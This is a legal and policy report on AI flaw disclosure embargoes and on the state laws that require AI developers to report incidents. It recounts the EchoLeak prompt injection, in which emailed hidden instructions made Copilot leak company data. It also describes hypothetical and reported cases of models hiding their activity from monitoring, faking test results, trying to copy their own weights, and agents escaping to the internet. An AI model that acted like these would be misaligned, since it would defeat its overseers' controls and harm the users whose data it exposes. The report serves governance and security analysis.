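# Mandatory incident reporting deadlines and coordinated disclosure embargoes for AI flaws

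## How disclosure embargoes and reporting deadlines work

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to whoever can fix it, and publishing the details only after a fix or an agreed date. A flaw here is a weakness in an AI model or the system around it that lets someone misuse it, subvert it or make it fail, which includes security vulnerabilities. Whoever discovers and reports the flaw is the finder. The embargo is the agreed period in which those who know of the flaw do not publish it. Software security researchers developed this practice over decades because publicly describing an unfixed flaw also shows attackers how to exploit it, and people who test AI systems have begun to borrow it.

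Various US laws require companies to report incidents to a government agency, their investors or their customers within a set time, sometimes only days. An incident is something that has already happened, such as a theft, an injury or a loss of control over a model, whether or not a flaw caused it. California, New York and Illinois have recently passed incident reporting laws for developers of the most advanced AI models.

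When attackers use a flaw that the developer has not yet fixed, the developer has a good reason to keep the flaw secret but a legal duty to report the incident. An honest report may reveal the flaw.

### From private report to publication

In a typical case, the finder emails the developer's security team, describes the flaw and gives the steps that reproduce it. The developer repeats those steps to confirm the flaw and then works on a fix, while the two sides agree on a publication date. If all goes well, the developer has released the fix by that date. The developer then publishes a short notice, called an advisory, and the finder publishes a technical account. The flaw usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

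When a developer does not answer, or a flaw involves several companies, a finder can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a group at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the group first checks the report and decides whether to take it on. It then tries to contact the vendor (the maker of the affected product) and plans to publish 45 days after its first attempt, or on another date negotiated with the finder.

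CERT/CC publishes vulnerabilities on schedule even if no fix exists. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* defends this practice on the grounds that, in CERT/CC's experience, finders who see no responsible way to publish often feel they must go public to force the vendor to act. A fixed date puts the same pressure on the vendor but gives it advance notice.

During an embargo, CERT/CC generally shares a flaw with anyone it trusts who can help solve it. This can include vendors whose products are unaffected, outside experts, its own sponsors, and critical infrastructure sites that it thinks are at risk. It also forwards reports about US government websites to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. A government body can therefore learn of an unfixed flaw even when no law requires anyone to report it.

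People disagree about whether the existence of a flaw needs to be secret. In July 2025, Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, began a trial in which it announced each report within about a week of making it. The notice named the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline would expire. Willis (2025), introducing the trial, called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", because the technical details stayed private. The people who package Linux for users are much stricter. They share embargoed flaws on private mailing lists, and under the terms in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, members may not even hint at a flaw outside the small team fixing it.

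### How long embargoes last

Each organisation sets its own embargo period, and the lengths are hard to compare because the periods start at different moments. The Linux lists count from the first message. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, the kernel's own security team counts from the day a fix is ready, so its seven days may follow weeks of private work.

Many finders have followed the example of Project Zero, whose "90 plus 30" policy ran from 2021 until 13 November 2026. A vendor had 90 days to fix a flaw, and if it met that deadline, its users had up to 30 more days to install the fix before Project Zero published the details. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaced this with a flat 90 days from the report, which will shrink in two steps. A vendor that ships its fix on day 85 now leaves its users five days to install it before publication. Three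 days after Project Zero's change, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a similar cut for flaws the company finds in other people's software.

| Organisation | Period starts | Length of embargo |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | First report | 45 days, with or without a fix |
| Project Zero (Silvanovich) | Report to the vendor | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 |
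| Anthropic | Report to the vendor | 90 days; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for others |
| Linux distributors' lists (Openwall) | First message to the list | 14 days at most, preferably under 7 |
| Linux kernel documentation | Fix ready | Up to 7 days, exceptionally 14 |

The Linux lists follow the rule fairly closely. Openwall counted 44 embargoed reports from January to July 2025, with an average embargo of just over seven days. The longest lasted about 20 days, so embargoes occasionally exceed the maximum.

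These timelines change once attackers start using a flaw, which is known as active exploitation. Anthropic then allows seven days, CERT/CC will probably publish early, and Project Zero moves the case to a separate Google policy. This partly reduces the conflict with reporting laws, because the event most likely to start a legal deadline also gives finders a reason to shorten the embargo.

### Why AI is shortening them

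A long embargo makes sense if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. Anthropic no longer believes this, because it is seeing more cases in which different parties find the same flaw, though it gives no figure. Silvanovich makes the same argument and adds that attackers can now use language models to work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so the old 30-day grace period after a fix gave users a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero also now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, which is too many to negotiate with vendors one by one.

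Smaller groups shortened their embargoes earlier. CPANSec (2026), which handles flaws in shared Perl code, decided in April to cut its default embargo from 28 days to 14, though it will extend that for a maintainer who asks. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, went further and called it a waste of time to handle AI-detected bugs on a private list. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* quotes his message, in which he wrote that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret".

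Even a very short embargo can fail. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw known as Dirty Frag secret for five days. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, third parties independently found the same class of flaw and published it within hours. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day. It is less clear whether those third parties used AI.

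The maintainers who receive the reports are divided over embargoes. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, an email thread among open-source security people, Stanley (2026) described processes "bursting at the seams". He said the volume of private reports was causing accidental leaks, and developers were pasting embargoed flaws into public AI services for help with fixes. He was tempted to give up on embargoes for anything an AI had found. Colleagues told him that new data takes around six months to reach a public model, which is longer than his projects' 90-day maximum embargo, and that finding flaws with AI still costs money. Dahlman (2026), in the same thread, asked how the flaw had been found, distinguishing a small model on a desktop computer from tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing at Anthropic. He also pointed out that dropping the embargo does not get a fix written.

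Vendors also told Silvanovich they worried that a harsh deadline might push them to fix a well-known finder's reports ahead of more serious flaws reported by others, or to stop trying to meet the deadline at all. Project Zero is therefore shortening its deadline in steps. *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026), written for the Linux company Red Hat, likewise argues that disclosure still needs a process that people run and trust, despite AI's speed.

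Dahlman's distinction between easy-to-find and hard-to-find flaws seems the most useful here. Secrecy helps little with the first kind and more with the second, although hard-to-find flaws become easier to find as models improve. The practical effect on reporting laws is modest. A 30-day embargo leaves less time than a longer one for an incident to occur while the flaw is secret, but a legal deadline of a few days is still much shorter than the embargo.

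### What differs when the flaw is in an AI model

Most of these policies were developed for ordinary software, where a fix is a change to some lines of code. Much of an AI model's behaviour comes from its training, and no single line makes it follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. The developer can retrain the model, which takes time and may disturb other behaviour, or add filters, which attackers may get past with new wording. Either way, the attack often still works, but less frequently. If an embargo lasts "until the fix", the parties need to agree on whether, for example, cutting an attack's success rate from 60% to 1% counts as a fix.

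Users may also have nothing to install. Developers run many AI models on their own servers, so a fix reaches every customer at once and a grace period for installation serves no purpose. But outsiders have trouble checking that the fix exists. Silvanovich notes that Project Zero has always struggled to tell whether vendors have fixed code that they do not ship to users. When anyone can download a model, however, the developer cannot update the copies already in circulation.

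Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* calls some flaws transferable, meaning that similar systems often share them. An embargo with a single developer does not work well for these flaws. Other developers' systems stay exposed because nobody has told them about the flaw, and when the first developer publishes it, attackers learn how to attack those systems too.

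*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, the 2025 paper with 34 authors that Longpre and Appel were summarising, addresses these problems fairly directly. It first proposes a standard AI flaw report that would identify the system, explain how to reproduce the flaw and name the policies the flaw violates. Where outputs vary, the report would include statistics on how often the bad output appears. The paper also proposes that developers pay for reports of flaws beyond security and promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. Its last proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes as perhaps the most ambitious of the proposals. The Center would pass each report to everyone affected, including data suppliers, app makers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would also set the embargo and handle requests for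 more time.

No such center exists yet, but some of the same people have built a tool that could supply it with reports. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) began *FLARE-AI* with a survey of 12 places that accept reports of AI flaws or incidents. They found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models plausibly have the same flaw. Anyone trying to run an embargo would first want to know whether the finder had already gone public or was about to, but only two of the reporting forms, CERT/CC's and Google's, included that question.

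FLARE-AI replaces the separate forms with one. The finder is asked whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool directs the finder to the proper authorities and does not take the report. The answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and a full report has up to 30. The finder can then download the report and keep control of it, or send it to a chosen list of developers, coordinators and databases. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described the tool, when it came out in July, as a demo that delivers reports to only a few organisations.

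Longpre and colleagues describe FLARE-AI as a coordination tool, not a compliance tool. It does not format reports for any particular regulator, so users should not expect a submission to meet a legal deadline. They also acknowledge that gathering flaws in one place creates a target for attackers, which is partly why the tool does not store reports centrally. Government may become more involved. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* notes federal calls for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse and presents FLARE-AI and CERT/CC as possible parts of that effort.

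### EchoLeak: an embargo with no legal deadline

In January 2025, the security firm Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a company's emails, documents and chats. An attacker only had to email hidden instructions to an employee, and Copilot would read them and send internal material outside the company without the employee clicking on anything. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, regarded this as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen other products.

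Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft promptly and kept quiet about it. Microsoft first tried to block the routes that the attack used, but this failed, partly because the AI behaved unpredictably. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, Microsoft had a fix ready by April. In May its engineers found further problems, which delayed the release. Microsoft applied the final fix to its servers that month, and Information Security Buzz told users they did not need to do anything. Microsoft published its advisory and Aim published its report on 11 June, according to SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

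Even if Aim reported the flaw on 31 January, the embargo lasted 131 days. CERT/CC's 45-day deadline would have expired by 17 March, before Microsoft had a fix. A 90-day deadline would have expired by 1 May, after Microsoft had a fix but before the further problems emerged. A strict deadline might therefore have made a working attack on corporate email public. It might also have made Microsoft move faster. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss thought five months was on the "very high side of something like this".

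No US reporting deadline interfered with any of this, because US reporting laws generally apply to incidents. From January to May, Microsoft had a serious unfixed flaw but no known incident, and it said no customers were affected, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months*. If Microsoft had discovered in March that someone had used EchoLeak to steal a customer's files, legal deadlines could have started while it still had no working fix.

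The word "known" matters because Microsoft ran the service and held the records, so Aim could hardly have checked for victims itself. A legal deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident depends on the company looking for incidents.

### What an embargo is worth in law

An embargo is a private and often informal promise. Project Zero announces its terms, and the vendor signs nothing. Posting to the Linux distributors' lists means accepting their conditions. The Linux kernel documentation warns that the kernel's security team is not a formal body and cannot enter non-disclosure agreements. Some finders do sign such agreements, or accept confidentiality terms in exchange for a reward, and a court may enforce either. CERT/CC advises finders to consider the legal implications before they report.

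An embargo, whatever its form, does not override a legal duty to report, because two parties cannot agree to cancel a duty that one of them owes under a statute. A company that missed a filing deadline could not use an embargo as its excuse unless the law allowed for delay. Lawyers usually write this into confidentiality agreements with a standard clause that lets a party disclose what the law requires, commonly on condition that it warns the other party first, where it lawfully can, and discloses no more than it must.

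Informal embargoes may have no exception for legal duties. The Openwall terms have none, and they forbid members to share a flaw even with the rest of their own organisation, which would seem to include its lawyers. A Linux distributor might learn of a flaw on the list and then suffer a break-in through it. The distributor must file whatever the law requires. Under the list's terms, it could ask the finder for permission. If it didn't get permission, it would have to treat the filing as a leak and tell the finder and the list at once, which would at least give them some warning.

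The distributor is in an awkward position because the flaw is in someone else's product. A developer reporting a flaw in its own product has usually not promised to keep it secret, and the finder, who has made that promise, seldom has a report to file.

### Four questions for each law

A legal duty to report overrides an embargo only to the extent that the law requires, so how much embargoed information could be exposed depends on the details of each law. Four questions help identify those details.

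1. What triggers the deadline? It may run from the incident itself, from the moment the company learns of it, or from a later decision that the incident is serious enough. Most US laws wait for an incident. China and the European Union also compel reports of some flaws that nobody has fixed.

2. Who receives the filing? A confidential report to one agency and a notice to every investor are very different things for an embargo, even if the wording is identical.

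3. What must the filing contain? If the company need only state that an incident occurred, and when, it reveals little more than Project Zero did in its early notices. A required description of the method of attack could give the flaw away. Even a bare notice carries some risk now that AI can search a named product for flaws so cheaply.

4. Who else can read it? The agency may pass the filing to other agencies, and members of the public may be able to request a copy unless a public-records exemption, a rule that lets a government withhold a document, covers it. A company that writes a candid report for one official needs to know where the report can go next.

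## California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

California's SB 53, the first of the three state laws on incidents at AI developers, has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315, officially the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, take effect on 1 January 2027.

The three laws share much of their wording. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 after an agreement to amend it, and the final version, which she signed in March 2026, copies long passages from SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) contrasted this similarity with the patchwork of state AI laws that some people had feared. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law modelled on the other two.

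All three laws require frontier developers to report incidents. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only very large training runs exceed. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as large frontier developers and have extra duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

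A company that builds a product on somebody else's model usually has no duty under these laws, even if it holds the best evidence of an incident. Matias and Zhang (2026) criticise New York's law on this point in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. They want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, because the developer of a model that anyone can download often cannot see what happens to it.

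### What counts as a critical safety incident

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use California's list of four critical safety incidents:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its outputs), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
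2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or help cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

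The first three categories all require harm. If someone stole a complete copy of a developer's most powerful model and nobody was hurt, the developer would have no critical safety incident to report. California's legislators chose to require harm. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists an amendment to the bill that narrowed certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

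Most embargoed flaws therefore don't have to be reported under these laws. Finding EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, would not have been a critical safety incident, and neither would using it to steal a customer's files, since stolen documents rarely injure anyone or cost $1 billion. Active exploitation changes that only when the consequences are extreme.

This is somewhat at odds with the California legislature's stated reason for wanting the reports. In the findings reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature said incident reports would help the government respond if dangerous new capabilities emerged. A report that isn't required until someone has died comes rather late for that purpose, though the delay does suit finders and developers who want to keep a flaw quiet while they fix it.

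### When a model deceives its developer

The deception category is the only one that requires no harm, and it is the one most likely to disturb an embargo.

Suppose an engineer reads the logs of a model that does routine coding work inside the company and finds that it has been editing its own activity records so that the monitoring software would not flag what it was doing. The logs are evidence of an incident and of two flaws, the model's tendency to deceive and the gap in the monitoring that let it succeed. The developer discovers all of this in one afternoon, but retraining the model may take weeks. Microsoft knew of the EchoLeak flaw for months without knowing of any incident, whereas this developer would have no such period.

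A finder outside the company can unintentionally cause a reporting deadline to begin during an embargo. If the finder builds a test designed to make a model deceive its developer, and the model does so, the result is not a critical safety incident, because the laws exclude such tests. The finder reports it privately, and the two sides agree on an embargo of weeks or months. The developer then searches its own records for the same behaviour, as it should. If it finds a serious case from ordinary use, it has discovered an incident, and a reporting deadline of days begins while the embargo is still in force.

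The exclusion covers only tests "designed to elicit this behavior", so deception that turns up in a test of something else can still count. Tests sometimes reveal unexpected behavior. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills in July 2026 when the agents found an unintended way to communicate with each other and got onto the internet.

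Developers have more discretion over the last part of the definition. A model that fakes a test result to finish a coding task has deceived its developer, but the developer could reasonably argue that this does not make a disaster that kills 50 people much more likely. A model that hides an attempt to copy its own weights is a much stronger case. Many cases fall between these two, and the laws leave the first decision about them to the developer. Matias and Zhang point out that no standards for AI incidents exist, so two developers are likely to classify the same behaviour differently. They also warn that some training methods reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that nobody has a reliable way to prevent this. Reporting in this category therefore depends on developers detecting behaviour that the model is hiding.

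In October 2026, three federal agencies, including CISA, published voluntary guidance that differs in scope from the state laws. It addresses what the administration calls "super intelligence control incidents". Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The incident need not involve deception or affect anyone outside the developer. The guidance also covers near-misses, which the state laws do not.

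The federal definition is narrower in one respect, because it excludes behaviour that an attacker directs, for example by hiding instructions in a document the model reads. The state laws have no such exception. If an attacker used a flaw like EchoLeak to make a model conceal its activity from its developer's monitoring, the model would arguably still have used "deceptive techniques" against the developer. The developer would have to report the incident if it also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. This would be rare, but it is the clearest way an ordinary security flaw under embargo could lead to a state filing without anyone being hurt.

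### When the deadline starts

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Trigger | "Discovering" the incident | A determination that an incident has occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
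| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |

California's law does not define "discovering". A developer might say it discovered an incident when an engineer first saw the evidence, or only when an investigation confirmed what the evidence meant.

Illinois avoids most of this problem. Its 72 hours start when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so the date on which the developer draws that conclusion does not matter. New York uses the same wording but first gives an alternative, 72 hours from a determination that an incident has occurred. The text does not specify which governs if the dates differ. The safer reading is that the earlier one does, because otherwise a developer could postpone the deadline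 by delaying its determination.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer notices gaps in a model's logs on 1 March 2027. On 4 March the safety team establishes that the model made the gaps to hide what it was doing, and on 10 March a committee formally classes this as a critical safety incident. In Illinois, a report would probably be due by 7 March. In New York, it would be due by 7 March on the safer reading and by 13 March on the other. In California, the deadline could be 19 or 25 March, though a strict official might argue for 16 March.

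An email from a finder could start the shorter deadlines. If the finder saw the deception in ordinary use and attached convincing evidence, the developer may have enough for a reasonable belief as soon as someone reads the message. A developer that takes a week to reproduce the problem, as security teams often do, would then miss the deadline in New York and Illinois.

None of the three laws lets a developer delay a report until the flaw is fixed, the finder consents or an embargo ends. California's 15-day deadline, the longest of the three, is half as long as the shortest embargo that Project Zero plans to offer.

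Under the 24-hour rule, a developer that finds that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public health department. The laws do not prescribe what the developer must disclose. An authority trying to prevent deaths will want to know how the attack works, so this disclosure is more likely than the formal report to contain a usable description of the flaw. A flaw that could soon kill people but has not yet been involved in a critical safety incident does not trigger the rule.

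### What the report must contain

California and New York require their agencies to set up a reporting mechanism that covers the same four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. Illinois's mechanism covers the same four, but the state's separate list of what a developer must include leaves out internal use.

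In the US federal rules for starting a lawsuit, a "short and plain statement" explains what happened without setting out all the evidence. For the engineer's discovery in the example, the statement might be that a model in internal use altered its activity records to avoid monitoring, and that the developer detected this on 4 March and suspended the model. That describes the incident but leaves out the task the model was given, the permissions that let it reach the records and how it chose which entries to change. Someone trying to repeat the behaviour would need at least some of those details.

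A finder's report must include enough detail for the developer to reproduce the flaw, while a state report only needs enough for officials to know that something has happened and how serious it is.

The developer reveals a little more in the reasons an incident qualifies than in the statement. To explain why a case of deception meets the definition, the developer has to identify the controls that the model subverted and explain why this raises the risk of a catastrophe. A knowledgeable reader would learn which safeguard failed. That would help an attacker, especially one who can use an AI system to search, but it would not give them working instructions.

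A developer can file a short report, but not a misleading one. New York and Illinois forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that reported the incident as resolved before fixing the flaw would risk violating this rule. It could safely write that it was still working on a fix and would supply technical details later. All three laws allow amended reports but do not require them, so a developer could file a bare report during the embargo and add the details once users were safe.

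Developers of downloadable models may have less to report. Hochul's memo on signing the first version of the RAISE Act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), set out an agreement that a report could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge if an unaffiliated party had modified the model. The final text has no such clause, but a developer could presumably still explain those limits, since nothing forbids it.

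Neither California nor New York appears to have asked for more than the four items so far. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) accepts reports through an online portal, and its public page for the portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, lists no items beyond those in the law. The statute requires a mechanism that "includes" the four, which seems to leave room for others.

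New York's office has a clearer power to add to them. The RAISE Act authorises it to consider further reporting requirements, and the first example in the text is information from after a critical safety incident. A follow-up report on causes and repairs would be the natural place for a full account of the flaw. If the office requires one, a deadline 30 days after the incident could easily fall before the fix and undermine an embargo, whereas a deadline counted from the fix would do little damage. The office is very new, however. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) appeared in September.

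Large frontier developers must also send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, even if no incident has occurred. These summaries deserve more attention from people who run embargoes, because they are the only regular filing under these laws that might cover an unfixed flaw. For example, if an assessment concludes that a model could evade the company's monitoring, an honest summary may describe such a flaw. Developers have more control over these summaries than over incident reports, because the summaries can be general and the schedule is somewhat negotiable.

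### Who can read a report

Each state exempts incident reports from its public-records law, so a journalist or an attacker who asks Cal OES for a copy can expect a refusal. But an exemption is weaker than a rule forbidding officials to release the report.

In California, Cal OES or the Attorney General may also send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. When they do, the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires them to "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity or national security. Illinois has the same rule. Officials in either state could still share a report that describes an unfixed flaw, as long as they had considered the risks first.

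New York's rule is looser. Its office may send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and it "may consider" the same security risks, so an official who ignored an embargo would not violate this clause. The office must, however, consider sending reports to the state Attorney General, who enforces the Act. New York is more careful about reports once they have been shared. Its exemption expressly covers any report the office has sent to another governmental entity, so another New York agency that received a copy could also refuse to release it.

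All three laws also restrict access inside the agency, but only to reports about internal use of models. California and Illinois limit access to staff with "a specific need to know", and New York limits it to staff "authorized to know". The restriction appears in the clauses about quarterly risk summaries, but it refers to "any reports" on internal use, so a developer could argue that it also covers an incident report in which the developer answered yes to the fourth item, on internal use. Reports of incidents involving public products have no such protection, even though outsiders can most easily exploit flaws in those products.

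Two of the exemptions appear to contain drafting mistakes. Illinois exempts employees' reports made "under Section 30" of its Act, but Section 30 concerns other legal duties and the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. New York exempts risk assessments made under its section 1421, but the requirement to send summaries of them is in section 1422. California's numbering is correct, and New York seems to have moved the clause without updating the reference. A court would probably read both provisions as the legislatures intended, but the uncertainty might still make a developer reluctant to send New York a candid description of its weaknesses.

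Each state must publish anonymised totals every year, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The totals must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity. Johnson (2025), writing for the news site CalMatters, noted that readers of California's report would not learn which models were involved. They may still be able to identify the developer because so few companies train models of this size, particularly if the report lists a single incident that has already been in the news.

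### After a report leaves the state agency

A state's exemption does not cover a report once it is sent to a federal agency, because state law cannot determine what a federal agency must release. The federal Freedom of Information Act would apply instead. The agency could probably withhold the details of an unfixed flaw under one of that act's exemptions, which include one for confidential business information and another for some law enforcement records, but it would have to defend that decision if the requester sued. CIRCIA, the federal law on cyber incident reports, protects reports that companies file under it, but a report that a state official forwarded would not obviously qualify.

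Sharing reports between states raises the same difficulty. Narayan proposes that New York share confidential AI safety reports with other states over a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help smaller states without their own reporting laws. But more people could leak a report, and each receiving state's public-records law would determine whether the public could obtain it, unless the states agreed on stricter rules.

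A public-records exemption usually does not prevent a judge from ordering a party to produce a document in a lawsuit, and a plaintiff can demand the developer's own copy without involving the state. The New York and Illinois laws give private individuals no right to sue over violations, but they leave remedies under other laws untouched, so someone injured in an incident could bring an ordinary negligence claim and use the report as evidence. None of the three laws prevents regulators or courts from using a report against the company that filed it.

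A developer can ask the judge for a protective order, which limits who may see a document and often keeps it out of the public file. Judges regularly grant these orders for trade secrets, and the case for protecting an unfixed flaw is at least as strong. Most lawsuits also move so slowly that the embargo would end long before anyone produced the report.

Litigation probably has a greater effect on what developers write in the first place. Hoefer observes that a candid report would show what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A developer's lawyers will therefore want the shortest report that satisfies the law, and so will anyone protecting an embargo. Such a report is safe for the state to hold, but the state will learn little from it. Matias and Zhang similarly complain that the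 RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting.

### Reports from finders

Members of the public can use the same reporting mechanisms, so a finder could report an incident directly to a state. The agencies must review reports from developers, but they "may" review reports from everyone else.

A finder's report of a critical safety incident seems to have the same public-records protection as a developer's. California and New York exempt reports submitted under the section that sets up the public reporting mechanism, and Illinois exempts any report of a critical safety incident that reaches its agency or its Attorney General. If a finder reports a flaw and none of the four listed events has happened, the report is not of a critical safety incident, and the exemption does not clearly apply. Other exemptions might, but the finder would be relying on an official to look for one.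 Cal OES's page offers confidential submission for critical safety incidents and risk summaries, and does not mention flaws. A finder with an embargoed flaw would do much better to take it to the developer or to CERT/CC.

Reporting to a state could also put the finder in breach of the embargo. Unlike a developer, an outside finder has no legal duty to report under these laws. If a finder signs a confidentiality agreement and then sends the details to Cal OES, the usual exception for disclosures required by law would not cover this voluntary disclosure. The finder also has no say in where officials send the report.

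Employees who find a flaw in their own company's model have somewhat better protection. Illinois forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the state about a serious danger, or to use contracts to stop them from doing so. California exempts reports from similar employees from its public-records law, and Illinois evidently meant to do the same. The RAISE Act has no equivalent provisions.

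### Accepting a federal report instead

All three states allow a developer to meet a federal standard in place of the state's reporting rule. The state must first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least roughly as strict as its own. A developer then declares that it intends to comply with the designated standard. If it breaches that standard, it also violates the state law.

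New York requires a developer that uses the federal route to send the state a copy of each critical safety incident report at the same time as it sends the report to federal authorities. California does not require the developer to send the state anything further.

Requiring developers to send New York a copy of their federal report could expose more than the state's ordinary rule does. New York's own form calls for a short statement, but a federal agency that helps companies defend against attacks may want to know exactly how the attack worked, and New York would receive that detail too. The state's public-records exemption should cover the copy, since the developer submits it under the same section of the Act, but so would New York's looser rule on passing reports to other bodies. A developer protecting an embargo might be better off filing a brief report with New York and a separate, fuller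 one with the federal agency, even though the federal route was meant to save it work.

Illinois has the strictest test for accepting a federal standard. The standard must also require independent audits substantially equivalent to the state's own, which begin in 2028. But a developer that qualifies is treated as complying with the whole Illinois Act, not just the reporting section.

The October 2026 federal guidance is the most obvious candidate for designation, since the laws accept guidance documents as well as binding rules, but it would probably struggle to qualify. It is voluntary, and its control incidents cover only part of the states' list, leaving out, for example, the theft of a model's weights by a person. Illinois would presumably also reject it for lacking an audit requirement. Stronger federal rules may follow. Hoefer reports that a White House task force has declared that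 developers must disclose incidents immediately, and has put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the disclosure process.

### Penalties, known filings and federal preemption

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million in each state. New York and Illinois raise the maximum to $3 million for later violations, while the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* keeps it at $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can seek these penalties.

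For a company that earns more than $500 million a year, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of revenue. A developer that cared only about the fine might well decide that keeping an embargo was worth more. In practice it would also have to consider its reputation, investors' reactions and the possibility of a wider investigation by the Attorney General. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the penalty clauses apply only to large ones.

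No filing under SB 53 has become public, but this is weak evidence that no one has filed, because the reports are exempt from disclosure and the state's first annual summary is not due until 2027. The law's definition of a reportable incident is so narrow that a year without any reports would be quite plausible.

The federal government may yet try to override these laws. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 aimed at state AI laws he considered burdensome, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order does not itself override any state law. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explained that a challenge would need further action by a federal agency or court, and advised companies to assume in the meantime that the California and New York requirements remained in force.

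Congress could override the states more directly. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president were unwilling to pass a similar law, according to the Springfield Business Journal. New York is still preparing to enforce its own law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the state had opened registration for large developers and Attorney General Letitia James had set up an enforcement team.

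A federal law might not change much for embargoes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that a possible federal bill already draws on core elements of the state laws. If Congress also borrowed the states' definition of a critical safety incident, developers would still not have to report most unfixed flaws.

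## The federal critical infrastructure law, CIRCIA

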